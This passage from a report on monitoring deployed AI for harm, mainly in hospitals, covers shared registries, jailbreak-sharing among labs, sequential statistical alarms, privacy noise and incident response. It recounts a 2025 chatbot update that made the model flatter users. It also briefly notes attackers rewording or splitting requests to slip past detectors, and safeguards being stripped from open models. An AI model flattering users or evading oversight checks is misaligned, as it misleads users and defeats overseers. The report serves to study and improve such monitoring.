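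The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American industry-led group, wants hospitals to publish how well each product works for them, using the same measures. It began with 11 health systems, including Kaiser Permanente and Stanford Medicine, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI embarks on post-deployment monitoring for AI as FDA oversight lags*. In June 2025, CHAI previewed its registry with the support of 36 health systems and AI companies (Orr-Ewing, 2025). But the registry was built around cards on which suppliers describe their own products, including their training data and intended use, and the preview slides show no pooled results from hospitals. In December 2026, CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, still considered proving that the tools work to be the industry's biggest obstacle, according to Hughes (2026), in *CHAI’s CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*.

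ECRI, a non-profit patient safety organisation, collects individual cases through a confidential reporting network, which it extended to AI errors and near misses in August 2026. *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) describes a survey of 124 hospital safety and quality leaders. In the past year, 31% had come across an AI output they thought was wrong or misleading, and 9% confirmed that an error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care. As with other reports of harm, neither the survey nor the network can show how often the tools make mistakes unless the number of uses is also known.

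### OpenMined's pilots

Outside hospitals, the non-profit OpenMined has built software called PySyft, which lets researchers study a company's data without seeing them. As with OpenSAFELY, the researcher develops a program on made-up data and the company runs it on the real data. The company reviews the program first and can refuse to run it.

OpenMined tested PySyft in 2023 with the Christchurch Call, a group of governments and online companies formed after the 2019 terrorist attack on two mosques in New Zealand. At the video site Dailymotion, researchers compared videos' sexual suggestiveness with how often the site's algorithm recommended them. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) reports that the researchers found the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

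Beers and Toner also mention similar work with Twitter and LinkedIn. However, *OpenMined*, a British government page on the project, lists only Dailymotion and LinkedIn as sites running the software, and names Twitter as a partner. Four outside researchers had access, and the software added noise to their results. One researcher produced statistics from both sites, but the pilot didn't combine the sites' data to look for a shared harm.

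In a later trial, Anthropic supplied a model and the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) supplied biology questions. The test ran on isolated hardware so that neither side could see the other's material, and both had to approve the program in advance. After setup, the test took less than two hours. But the model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, and the questions were also public, so a failure of the protection would not have exposed anything confidential.

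Beers and Toner conclude that companies can no longer use privacy, security or trade secrets as conclusive excuses to refuse outside researchers. The pilots don't justify a conclusion that strong, since Beers and Toner also say that the largest models would need significant engineering work. Examining stored chatbot logs should be easier, because the researcher's program doesn't have to run the model. The main obstacle to examining logs is getting the owner's permission. In every pilot the owner could refuse any question, which is why Beers and Toner suggest laws that would make companies cooperate with important research.

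### What rival AI developers tell each other

Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI already exchange some safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its members signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains that they may share three kinds of information:

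- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards)
- threats, such as attempts to break into or manipulate a model
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop biological weapons

Companies may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and used the information to improve their safeguards, but doesn't say how many attacks this prevented.

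The agreement is useful for its purpose, but it doesn't produce a count of harm to users. If a company found that a new model was encouraging more delusions, the finding would not obviously fit any of the three categories. The Forum deliberately keeps the scope narrow so that technical teams receive information they can act on. The companies also have much more reason to warn each other about jailbreaks, which often work on several models, than to tell a competitor that their own product hurt somebody.

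### Why AI companies have not built a Sentinel

The conflict of interest that discourages a provider from looking for harm in its own logs also discourages it from pooling what it finds. Secure aggregation would hide each company's count, but the combined count wouldn't show which product was causing the harm. Sentinel's insurers don't have this conflict. Their closest equivalent in AI is a deployer, such as a hospital that uses a model it didn't make.

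Another problem is that companies may define their measures differently. As the mental-health figures showed, one company may count people while another counts conversations. If companies add such numbers together under masks, the total is meaningless, and nobody can detect the error from the numbers. The Forum warns that companies would interpret a vague definition of an incident differently, while a very broad one would make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones.

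Companies also have to consider competition law, though the current dispute is mostly about whether they may agree to slow down AI development. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports on a suit accusing the four companies of making such an agreement. The companies have asked for an exemption from antitrust law, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted regulators to explain what kinds of cooperation they would accept.

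Sharing counts of harm threatens competition much less than agreeing to delay products does. The lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. According to Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, a US Senate bill would create a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats, but counts of wrong doses or worsened delusions might not qualify.

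The most sensitive column in a shared table would probably be the number of uses, because it shows rivals how quickly a new product is growing. American regulators once had a rule of thumb for healthcare providers that exchanged price and cost data. A third party had to collect the data, which had to be more than three months old, and each published figure had to combine at least five providers, none contributing more than a quarter. They withdrew this guidance in 2023, but it shows the kind of precautions they had in mind. The three companies in the example would not have met these conditions, since C alone supplied 65% of the total. A three-month delay would also make the figures much less useful for a model that the company may soon replace.

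A mandate like Sentinel's could overcome most of these obstacles, but no American agency has one for general-purpose chatbots.

### Who could run a shared network

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create their own AI standards body. OpenAI confirmed this in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The companies hope to launch the body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that it would set standards for testing models and reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

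This body could settle the definitions that a shared table needs. It is modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokerage firms. But FINRA gets its power from federal law, which requires most of these firms to join and puts FINRA under a government regulator. The planned AI body would have no government oversight. The companies had wanted some, but a draft executive order did not win enough support within the Trump administration. The companies have not announced what the body could do to a member that refused to report.

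An independent coordinator would have less reason to protect the companies. It could write the definitions, check that everyone applied them, and decide how much detail to publish. But Bluemke and colleagues point out that any overseer with access to everyone's information could misuse it too. Secure aggregation can reduce this risk if the coordinator chooses the right counts to combine. For example, it could add up the counts from fifty hospitals separately for each model version. It would then learn that one version had written 200 wrong doses, but not how many came from each hospital. Hospitals might report more honestly if nobody could use the figures to rank them.

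A government agency with the right powers can compel companies to answer, while a non-profit can only ask, though it may worry users less. Sentinel combines the two, with the FDA supplying the authority and a contractor running the coordinating centre.

ECRI could become a similar coordinator for medical AI. Its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said in November 2026 that it had an FDA contract to help develop a way to evaluate AI devices across hospitals and over time, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI was still looking for hospitals to take part, and Schabacker gave no timetable. The contract is for medical devices, so it would not cover general chatbots.

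The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less information with each other if sharing it triggers a duty to report to a regulator. The warning is plausible, although the Forum represents the companies that would have to report. A law could avoid the problem by requiring companies to report regular counts of agreed harms while exempting their confidential exchanges about jailbreaks.

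### Models that return no logs

A network of providers would miss most uses of openly released models, because their developers receive no logs. A network of deployers would capture more of these uses, because a hospital that runs an open model on its own computers has both the logs and the health records. It can therefore report the same counts as a hospital that rents a model from OpenAI.

Each hospital would need to record which model it used. People often modify open models and share the results under similar names. A hospital may also compress a model to run it on cheaper hardware, and compression can change how often the model makes mistakes. A fingerprint of the model file would show whether two hospitals were using identical copies. If they weren't, a coordinator could still compare their error rates, but it shouldn't assume they were testing the same product.

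People who run open models at home to avoid monitoring can also make the remaining figures misleading. If the people behind a fifth of the 475 flagged conversations did this, the companies' total would fall to 380 even if nobody's delusions had improved. Hospitals would still treat some of these people, and families could still report what happened, but somebody would have to ask which model they had been using.

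## Detecting a harm quickly enough

An organisation that counts flags every week has to decide when a rise is big enough to investigate. More people get hurt if it waits for overwhelming evidence, but if it reacts to every bad week, its staff will spend their time on false alarms and may stop taking alarms seriously. Vaccine researchers developed a statistical test for this problem about twenty years ago. The test suits AI monitoring well when somebody has already defined the harm and the harm happens often enough to count.

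### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

Analysts usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce it less than 5% of the time. That figure assumes they test the data once. If they test the running total every week, each test adds another chance of a false alarm. With a standard test, the probability of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five evenly spaced looks and about 32% after fifty.

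A sequential test requires stronger evidence at each look than a single test would, so that the chance of a false alarm over the whole period stays at 5%. As *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains, analysts calculate the alarm limit before they start, using the number of looks they plan and the amount of data they expect at each one. They raise an alarm as soon as a result exceeds that limit.

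The Vaccine Safety Datalink pioneered this kind of monitoring with weekly data from health records. *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal* (Kulldorff and Silva, 2015) reports that the Datalink was checking all new childhood vaccines this way by 2015. The Datalink uses the maximised sequential probability ratio test, which Kulldorff and colleagues described in full in 2011.

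### The vaccine test

Let m be the number of harmful events that analysts would expect if the product caused no extra harm, and c the number they observe. Whenever c is larger than m, they calculate

c ln(c/m) − (c − m)

This is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability of seeing c events if the product multiplies the risk and the probability of seeing c events if it doesn't. In an older version of the test, analysts had to choose the size of the increase in advance, such as a doubling, and the results depended heavily on that choice. The maximised version uses the increase that best fits the data, which is always c/m.

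Analysts compare the result with a limit from a table. The limit depends on how long they plan to keep monitoring, measured in expected events:

| Planned length of monitoring | Limit |
|---|---|
| 10 expected events | 3.47 |
| 50 | 3.82 |
| 100 | 3.95 |
| 1,000 | 4.32 |

Longer monitoring needs a higher limit because it gives chance more opportunities to produce an alarm.

In its basic form, the test can raise an alarm after a single event. If a company expects 5 flags per 100,000 conversations and plans to monitor until it reaches 50 expected flags, one flag in the first 160 conversations would trigger an alarm. Kulldorff and Silva suggest requiring a minimum of three to six events. This rules out the earliest false alarms, so the limit can be lower afterwards, 3.54 instead of 3.82 if the minimum is three. It also often shortens the average wait.

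### How soon the test would have caught rofecoxib

Rofecoxib, a painkiller sold as Vioxx, increased the risk of heart attacks. More than 80 million people took it between May 1999 and September 2004, when its manufacturer withdrew it. Brown and colleagues (2007), in *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks*, ran the sequential test on past records from nine American health plans as if the data were still arriving. They tried it on five harms that doctors already knew about and on two pairs of drugs and conditions with no known link. The test raised an alarm for four of the five known harms, 13 to 39 months after monitoring began, and for neither of the unrelated pairs.

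Richard Platt, a member of the team, presented the rofecoxib result to an Institute of Medicine meeting. *Using health plan data to improve post-marketing safety* (Platt, 2007) reports that the alarm would have come in month 34, after 28 heart attacks among new users in a population of 7 million. The drug was on sale for 64 months. New users' risk of a heart attack was 1.79 times that of people taking naproxen, an older painkiller. That implies about 15.6 expected heart attacks, for which the formula gives 3.9, close to the limits in the table.

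Platt estimated that a network covering 100 million people would have detected the harm by the second or third month. Fourteen times as many people would have 28 heart attacks in about a fourteenth of the time only if the drug caused harm straight away. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) found a clear increase in risk only among British patients who had taken rofecoxib continuously for more than three months, so Platt's estimate was probably too optimistic.

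The choice of comparison also affected the timing. Moslemzadeh and colleagues detected the harm after two years of sales when they compared patients' drug use just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patients' earlier use. It took three years of sales for the harm to show up when they compared these patients with similar patients who had stayed well. In *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018) found a strong association in European records as early as the third quarter of 2000. But their method did not fully adjust for differences between patients, and they warn that researchers often get access to such data six months to a year late.

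Records still gave an earlier warning than voluntary reports. In the World Health Organization's database of suspected drug reactions, the association crossed the usual threshold only in the last quarter of 2004, after the withdrawal. About 93% of the reported heart attacks had happened before the withdrawal, but most people reported them only after the publicity.

All these researchers knew which harm to look for, and an earlier alarm might not have persuaded anyone. A clinical trial in 2000 had already found more heart attacks with rofecoxib than with naproxen, but some people supposed this was because naproxen protected the heart. Platt's result compared the same two drugs, so people could have explained it the same way.

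### A worked example for AI

Suppose a model normally produces 5 flags for serious harm in every 100,000 conversations, and a new version raises this to 7.5. Assume for now that every flag is correct and that the company plans to monitor until it reaches 50 expected flags, which makes the limit 3.82.

After 200,000 conversations, the company expects 10 flags and sees about 15. The formula gives 1.08, far below the limit. After 700,000 conversations, it expects 35 and sees about 53, which gives 3.99 and raises the alarm. With 52 flags, the result would have been 3.59 and monitoring would have continued. If the company had looked only once, at this point, it would have needed 46 flags for a significant result. It needs seven more because it checks continuously.

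Chance can make the alarm come earlier or later. For an increase of this size, Kulldorff and Silva calculate that the average alarm comes at between 20 and 33 expected events, depending on the planned length of monitoring. A test that stops at 50 expected events misses the increase about one time in five, compared with about one time in fifty if it continues to 100.

False flags make the test much slower. If the software also wrongly flags 100 harmless conversations in every 100,000, the total rises from 105 to 107.5, an increase of just 2.4%. The test then needs about 15 million conversations, roughly twenty times as many as before. A second check of the kind described earlier, which removes 95 of the 100 false flags but loses one true flag in five, would bring this down to about 2 million. The time this takes depends on how heavily people use the model:

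| Flags the company counts | Conversations needed | One hospital (5,000 uses a day) | Fifty hospitals | Chatbot with a million conversations a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True flags only | 700,000 | 140 days | 3 days | 17 hours |
| Flags that pass a second check | 2 million | 13 months | 8 days | 2 days |
| All flags | 15 million | 8 years | 2 months | 15 days |

The largest chatbots handle far more than a million conversations a day, so monitoring them could reveal the harm sooner. A single hospital might never find the harm without a better detector or a partnership with other hospitals.

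These calculations assume that the company knows the expected number exactly. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, describes a case where the expected number was wrong. The Datalink team tested its methods on an old whooping cough vaccine that was known to cause more seizures than its replacement, but the old vaccine appeared safer. Recorded seizure rates had been rising over the years, probably because the health plans had become better at collecting data, and this made the newer vaccine look worse.

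The same could easily happen with AI. If a software update raised the false flags from 100 to 102.5 per 100,000, the test would raise the same alarm as if the model had become more harmful. A provider can reduce this risk by keeping a random group of users on the old version for a while and running the same detector on both groups. Anything that affects both groups equally, such as a frightening news story, then cancels out. Chance now affects both counts, though, so the provider would need about 1.5 million conversations on each version instead of 700,000 on the new one.

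A company will also want to watch many harms at once. If it ran 200 tests, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, it should expect about ten false alarms even if nothing had changed. Dolin and colleagues instead recommend methods that control the share of alarms that are false.

### What privacy noise does to the test

A provider that tests its own logs can use exact counts. If it sends the counts to somebody else, it may need to add noise to protect its users. In the worked example, the alarm depends on an excess of 18 flags. Suppose epsilon is 1 and each conversation comes from a different person. The effect of the noise depends mostly on who adds it:

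| Who adds the noise | Typical size of the noise in the total (standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| One trusted coordinator | 1.4 |
| Each of 1,000 hospitals | 45 |
| Each user's own device | 800 |

The coordinator's noise hardly matters, because chance alone already makes a count of 35 vary by about 6. If a thousand hospitals each add the same amount of noise instead, some of it cancels, but the total still grows with the square root of the number of hospitals and hides the excess of 18. Secure aggregation can solve this problem because nobody sees any single hospital's count, so each hospital needs to add only a small share of the noise and the total can stay close to 1.4.

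If users don't trust anyone with their answers, each device has to add its own noise. In one common method, 73% of the time the device reports truthfully whether its conversation had a flag, and the other 27% it gives the opposite answer. Nearly 190,000 of the 700,000 devices would then report a flag that did not exist. Analysts can subtract the number of false answers they expect, but chance still leaves an error of about 800. For the excess to reach three times the noise, they would need about 13 billion conversations from different people, which is more than the world's population.

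Releasing results repeatedly also makes each one noisier, because the releases share each person's privacy budget, the total epsilon the organisation allows across all results that include that person's data. Suppose a hospital publishes its running total weekly for the 20 weeks it needs to detect the harm. A conversation from the first week is in all 20 totals. To keep the overall epsilon at 1, the hospital can use only 0.05 for each release, so the noise in each total grows from 1.4 to 28.

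The hospital would do better to publish only the new flags each week. Each conversation then appears in one release, which can use the full epsilon of 1. Adding up the 20 weekly counts gives a combined error of about 6, the same size as ordinary chance variation. Publishing every day would raise the combined error to 17, almost as large as the excess itself, so publishing more often can make a harm harder to detect. If a patient comes in every week, the weekly releases give that patient a total epsilon of 20, at which the privacy guarantee is very weak.

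The hospital could also run the test itself and publish only whether the result has crossed the limit. Differential privacy has a method for this, in which a long series of "not yet" answers and one final "yes" together use no more than a single epsilon of the privacy budget. Each comparison has more noise than a single count, but the hospital can check every day without using more of the budget. Outsiders would no longer see the weekly figures and would have to trust the hospital to run the test correctly.

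### ChatGPT's flattering update

A fast test helps only if it measures the right thing. For example, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company released an update in April 2025 that made ChatGPT flatter people, despite having several kinds of checks in place.

OpenAI's automated tests of the new model generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly identified sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it chose to rely on the good results despite the testers' unease.

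The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it could see something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had enough data to detect a rise in even a rare harm quickly, but it wasn't counting flattery, so more data would not have helped. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Even if each user had only one conversation a week, a 50% rise in a harm that normally affects 5 in 100,000 conversations would have set off the alarm in about 15 minutes, assuming accurate flags.

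The measures OpenAI did have may have been misleading. It had started to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the model, which it believes probably made the model more agreeable. It then judged the updated model partly by whether users liked it. A sequential test on thumbs-down ratings might have shown the update to be an improvement. A monitoring scheme therefore needs at least some measures that the provider does not also use to train the model, such as outside experts' ratings of a random sample of replies.

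OpenAI has since promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let testers' concerns stop a release even when the quantitative results look good. These changes should catch the same fault if it returns. The testers' vague sense that something was off was the best early warning the company had for faults that nobody had named.

### When the product keeps changing

An AI product can change several times in a month, and the changes may not affect everybody. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, complained for six weeks that its work had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes. LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, gives the dates:

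- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning that the model did before answering, to make it faster.
- On 26 March, a bug began to make the model repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning during a session.
- On 16 April, a new instruction limited the model to 25 words between the steps of a task. Anthropic removed it four days later.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users described very different symptoms. Customers using Claude through Anthropic's API were unaffected. A table that separated traffic only by model name would have mixed these groups together.

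Mixing affected and unaffected conversations makes a harm much harder to detect. Suppose a change raises the rate of harm by 50% but affects only a tenth of conversations. The overall rate rises by 5%, and the test needs at least 70 million conversations instead of the 700,000 it would need if the change affected all of them. If the provider records which settings each conversation used, it can test the affected tenth separately and detect the harm after about 7 million conversations in total. But it then has to run more tests, some of which will raise false alarms.

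Small deployers may not collect enough data before the provider replaces the model. A hospital with 5,000 uses a day would expect only 7.5 flags in a month. In Kulldorff and Silva's tables, a test that stops between 5 and 10 expected events detects a 50% increase in harm only 19% to 28% of the time, and a doubling only 45% to 69% of the time. The hospital could ask the provider to let it keep each version longer, but it would then also wait longer for any safety improvements. If fifty such hospitals pooled their counts, they could usually finish the test before the next update.

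### When the correct answer arrives late

The test also assumes that a harm shows up soon after the model causes it. This is often untrue for hospital software, because a missed fracture may take two weeks to be discovered and a missed cancer far longer. The time to detect a fault is therefore the time to see enough cases plus the time to learn the correct answers.

Pooling shortens the time needed to collect enough cases, but not the time a harm takes to become apparent. Suppose the fracture software described earlier gets worse and misses 30 fractures in every 10,000 X-rays instead of 20. The test needs about 17,700 X-rays to detect the change. A hospital that takes 100 a day would need about six months, plus two weeks for the last patients to return. Ten such hospitals together would need 18 days plus the same two weeks. But if the software looked for a cancer that usually takes a year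 to reveal itself, even a thousand hospitals would have to wait a year.

Analysts also have to avoid treating missing answers as good news. The most recent weeks look safer than they were, because many of the patients who will come back haven't done so yet. *Active Surveillance for COVID-19 Vaccine Safety Using Sequential Analysis in Korea* corrected for this in its monthly sequential tests by reducing the expected number of events to the number that would normally have reached the database by then. If only 60% of missed fractures usually come to light within a week, a hospital should expect to know about only 60% of last week's.

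Dolin and colleagues propose starting with a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The hospital compares the software's current patients and images with those from before deployment. If the hospital has bought a new scanner or begun to treat older patients, the software may be working under conditions it was not designed for. A change like this doesn't prove that the software has become less accurate, but the hospital can use it to decide what to investigate.

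The hospital then tests accuracy directly. It decides in advance how large a drop would matter, such as a fall of two percentage points in the share of fractures found, and tests whether the drop exceeds it. Experts have to supply the correct answers for a sample of cases, which takes time and money. Dolin's group suggests choosing the most informative cases, often those where the software's confidence is lowest. Another option is to use an earlier result as a substitute, such as whether a patient returned to hospital within 30 days when the question is what happens within 90 days. Substitutes can become misleading if, for example, the hospital changes its rules for readmitting people.

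Checking only overall accuracy can also miss a serious problem, because software that gets slightly better for most patients and much worse for children may keep the same average. A hospital can test each group separately, but the tests take longest for small groups, and Dolin and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems. Their proposal covers only software that makes predictions, such as a diagnosis or a risk score. A model that writes discharge summaries can go wrong in many more ways, and there is often no single correct summary to compare its output with.

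### When one case is too many

No hospital or company should wait for 53 cases before acting if one case could kill many people. The sequential test could raise an alarm after a single case of someone using a model to help make a biological weapon, because the expected number of such cases is close to zero, but the alarm would come after the model had already helped.

A system that adds noise for differential privacy cannot reliably detect a single case, because the noise hides an attacker's conversation as well as a patient's. If epsilon is 1 and the system raises an alarm 95% of the time when one dangerous conversation is in the data, the definition of differential privacy requires it to raise an alarm at least 86% of the time when that conversation is absent.

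People who misuse a model also react to the monitoring, whereas a vaccine's side effects don't change because the Datalink tracks them. An attacker whose request fails can reword it, open a new account or divide the work into harmless-looking parts. A fall in flags may therefore mean that fewer people are attempting misuse or that attackers have learned to avoid the detector.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty ways to monitor or control AI systems while people are using them. The basic technology for fifteen was already in commercial use, but Ansari concludes that it is reliable only when the deployer cooperates and the user has low or medium skill. None of the twenty was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. People who retrain an open model can also remove the safeguards built into it.

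Harms of this kind need a live check, in which software examines the request and the reply before the user receives the reply or an agent carries out the action. The software can then refuse, ask for confirmation or pass the conversation to a person. This check doesn't need long-term logs, although detecting an attack spread over many requests may still require a review of past activity.

A live check makes sense when one case could do severe or permanent harm, when the danger is visible in the conversation, and when there is still time to prevent it. Requests for help with a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack meet these conditions. So does an agent that is about to delete a hospital's records, or a draft prescription for ten times the normal dose. A person who describes a plan for suicide also needs a response in that conversation, because a model update two weeks later may come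 too late to help them.

Many other harms don't meet these conditions. A live check can't detect a missed wrist fracture if the checking software makes the same mistake as the software that missed it. Flattery does harm across thousands of replies that may each seem harmless, and a single conversation may give little sign that a user's delusion is getting worse over several months. To detect these harms, providers and hospitals need counts, follow-up and reports from the people affected.

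Live checks also make mistakes, and users notice them at once. With the error rates used above, a live check would interrupt 20 harmless conversations for every harmful one it stopped. That may be acceptable if the interruption is a message giving a crisis line number, but much less so if the software refuses to tell a nurse the safe dose of a drug during an emergency. A provider should therefore count the people its live checks wrongly interrupt, and apply a sequential test to that number too.

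## Acting on a signal and learning from the result

In April 2026, clinicians at Duke University's health system tested whether Scout, a tool that uses a language model to search patients' records, could draft discharge summaries. They found that it occasionally misread doses written out in words and added them up wrongly. According to *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (2026), the team added a safeguard to the task they were testing, then to its saved version, and then to the standing instructions Scout follows for every user.

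A statistical alarm can show that wrong doses have become more common, but someone still has to find out why, fix the fault and check that the fix worked.

### From an alarm to a repair

Before changing anything, staff should confirm that the harm itself has increased. They can check whether someone updated the detector, whether different people have started using the model, and whether experts agree with a random sample of the flags. American agencies similarly checked a possible rise in strokes after Covid vaccination against other databases in 2023.

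Staff then look for the cause in individual cases. In May 2026, Duke's team found a second fault in Scout, which is supposed to answer only when it has evidence from the patient's record. Scout checked for that evidence only once, at the end of the search. If the search component failed partway through, Scout could in principle write an answer without evidence. The team moved the check to just before Scout writes its answer and added two tests that Scout has to pass before every new release.

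The organisation then has to choose a response, and it may need a quick one while it works on a lasting one. The speeds here are rough:

| Response | Typical speed | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Warn users or staff | Hours | People may ignore the warning |
| Block the affected use | Hours | Everyone loses the benefits of that use |
| Change the instructions or the surrounding software | Hours to days | The change may cause faults elsewhere |
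| Restore the previous version | About a day | Faults that the update had repaired come back |
| Retrain the model | Weeks or more | The new model needs testing from the start |

A hospital that finds wrong doses could stop using the model for medication lists that afternoon and keep using it for the rest of the summary while it waits for the supplier to fix the problem.

A hospital that finds a problem should also tell the supplier and other hospitals. Duke's safeguard protects Scout's users, but another hospital may have built a similar tool on the same model. Even within Duke, staff could not sort problems quickly enough through informal channels as more people used Scout, so they replaced those channels with a reporting form inside the tool.

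### Stanford's monitoring plans

Many hospitals have nobody assigned to do all this. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of American hospitals monitored their AI after introducing it in 2024, and most of those did not check continuously for drift. In interviews for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, staff mostly described improvised methods. One recalled that about five years earlier, "we weren't monitoring anything".

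Stanford Health Care assigns the work in advance. Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe plans that specify what to measure, when to review it, who must act if it changes and what they should do. The plans cover three areas. The owners listed here come from OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a software vendor's summary of the work:

| Area | Question | Who is responsible |
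|---|---|---|
| System integrity | Is the software running, and has a change to another hospital system broken it? | Data and operations engineers |
| Performance | Are its results still accurate as patients and medical practice change? | Data scientists and clinical computing specialists |
| Impact | Does it still benefit clinicians and patients? | Business analysts and the managers who own the service |

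According to OwnYourAI, Stanford had written plans for 12 AI systems. One uses a language model to look for inpatients who might benefit from hospice care. Stanford expanded the use of this system after reviewing all three areas.

Another system looks for peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries, often in the legs, that doctors often miss. Stanford Medicine's *Stanford develops AI tool to identify peripheral artery disease* explains that the hospital uses the model's results to send patients a symptom questionnaire. The impact review found that some steps after the prediction were not meeting their targets. After staff changed the workflow, more patients had a diagnostic work-up.

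A supplier watching only the model's predictions could have missed this problem, because the predictions may have been accurate. But OwnYourAI gives no figures for the improvement, and a rise in work-ups doesn't show that patients had fewer heart attacks or amputations.

Keyes and colleagues acknowledge that the effort and cost may be too much for hospitals with few resources. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement reports that some organisations give each model three owners (a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist), but that most health systems lack the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring.

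### How quickly repairs and errors spread

Doctors took 25 years to adopt beta-blockers widely, whereas OpenAI took about a day to restore ChatGPT's earlier version after the update that made it flatter users. Changing medical care can mean retraining many doctors, but a provider can update a model for everyone at once. A new fault can therefore reach users as quickly as a repair. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) warns that when health software keeps adjusting its own decisions, failures can spread "rapidly and silently" unless someone monitors it.

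Releasing an update to a few users first limits the damage, but it doesn't reduce the number of people harmed before the alarm. In the earlier example of a chatbot with a million conversations a day, a full release of the faulty update causes 25 extra cases of serious harm a day, or about 18 in the 17 hours before the sequential test raises an alarm. If the company releases the update to only a tenth of users, the alarm takes a week, and about 18 extra cases still occur before it.

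The benefit of a gradual release comes after the alarm. If the company needs four days to find the cause and withdraw the update, a full release causes another 100 cases in that time, while a release to one-tenth of users causes 10. A gradual release therefore helps most when the investigation is slow or the harm takes weeks to appear.

US medical device rules allow some changes without a new review each time. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, describes how a manufacturer's original application to the FDA can include a plan for making and testing future changes. The maker of software that helps clinicians assess skin lesions could use such a plan to add support for new smartphone cameras, but not to start selling the software to patients.

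As of early 2026, the FDA had not authorised any medical AI that changes its own parameters automatically. Price writes that letting a hospital language model adjust every day to new patient data is "almost certainly a bad idea", because nobody would have validated the changes and the model could learn from quirks in the data.

### Did the repair work?

A fall in harm after a repair is weaker evidence that the repair worked than it looks. Organisations usually act when a count is unusually high, and an unusually high count tends to fall by itself. For example, a hospital might average two wrong doses a month and rewrite the model's instructions whenever it finds four or more. Even if the new instructions did nothing, the next month would have fewer than four wrong doses about six times in seven.

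Random assignment solves this problem, because chance and outside events then affect both groups. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York, began using it in January 2018 to test its own routines. It had been making about 19,000 phone calls a year to recently discharged patients, hoping to keep them out of hospital. *Creating a Learning Health System through Rapid-Cycle, Randomized Testing* (Horwitz, Kuznetsova and Jones, 2019) reports that staff at one hospital called patients with odd record numbers and not those with even numbers. Among 3,267 patients, the calls made no difference to the use of hospital care within 30 days or to how patients rated their stay.

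Record numbers aren't truly random, but the team confirmed that the two groups were similar. The hospital had too few staff to call every patient, so the test did not reduce the number who got a call.

NYU Langone completed ten such tests in the first year, with a support team that cost less than $350,000 a year. Letters reminding patients about overdue care had no effect. Three new versions of an alert about smoking did better, and the best was the one telling doctors they could bill for the counselling. Horwitz and colleagues estimated that using it everywhere would lead to 1,842 more prescriptions a year for stop-smoking medicines.

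The tests also exposed faults that nobody was looking for. In a trial of a flu vaccination reminder, the software produced 91,168 alerts over 3,941 patient-days, or about 23 per patient per day, and some appeared in the operating theatre.

That trial was flawed because the software assigned each patient to one version of the alert. Nurses look after many patients, so nearly every nurse saw both versions. In the next alert trial, the team assigned whole medical practices instead. AI companies face the same problem if they test two models with the same doctor, because a bad draft from one model may make the doctor check the other's drafts more carefully.

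Assigning whole hospitals avoids this but requires more data, because results within a hospital tend to be alike. The number of cases has to grow by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

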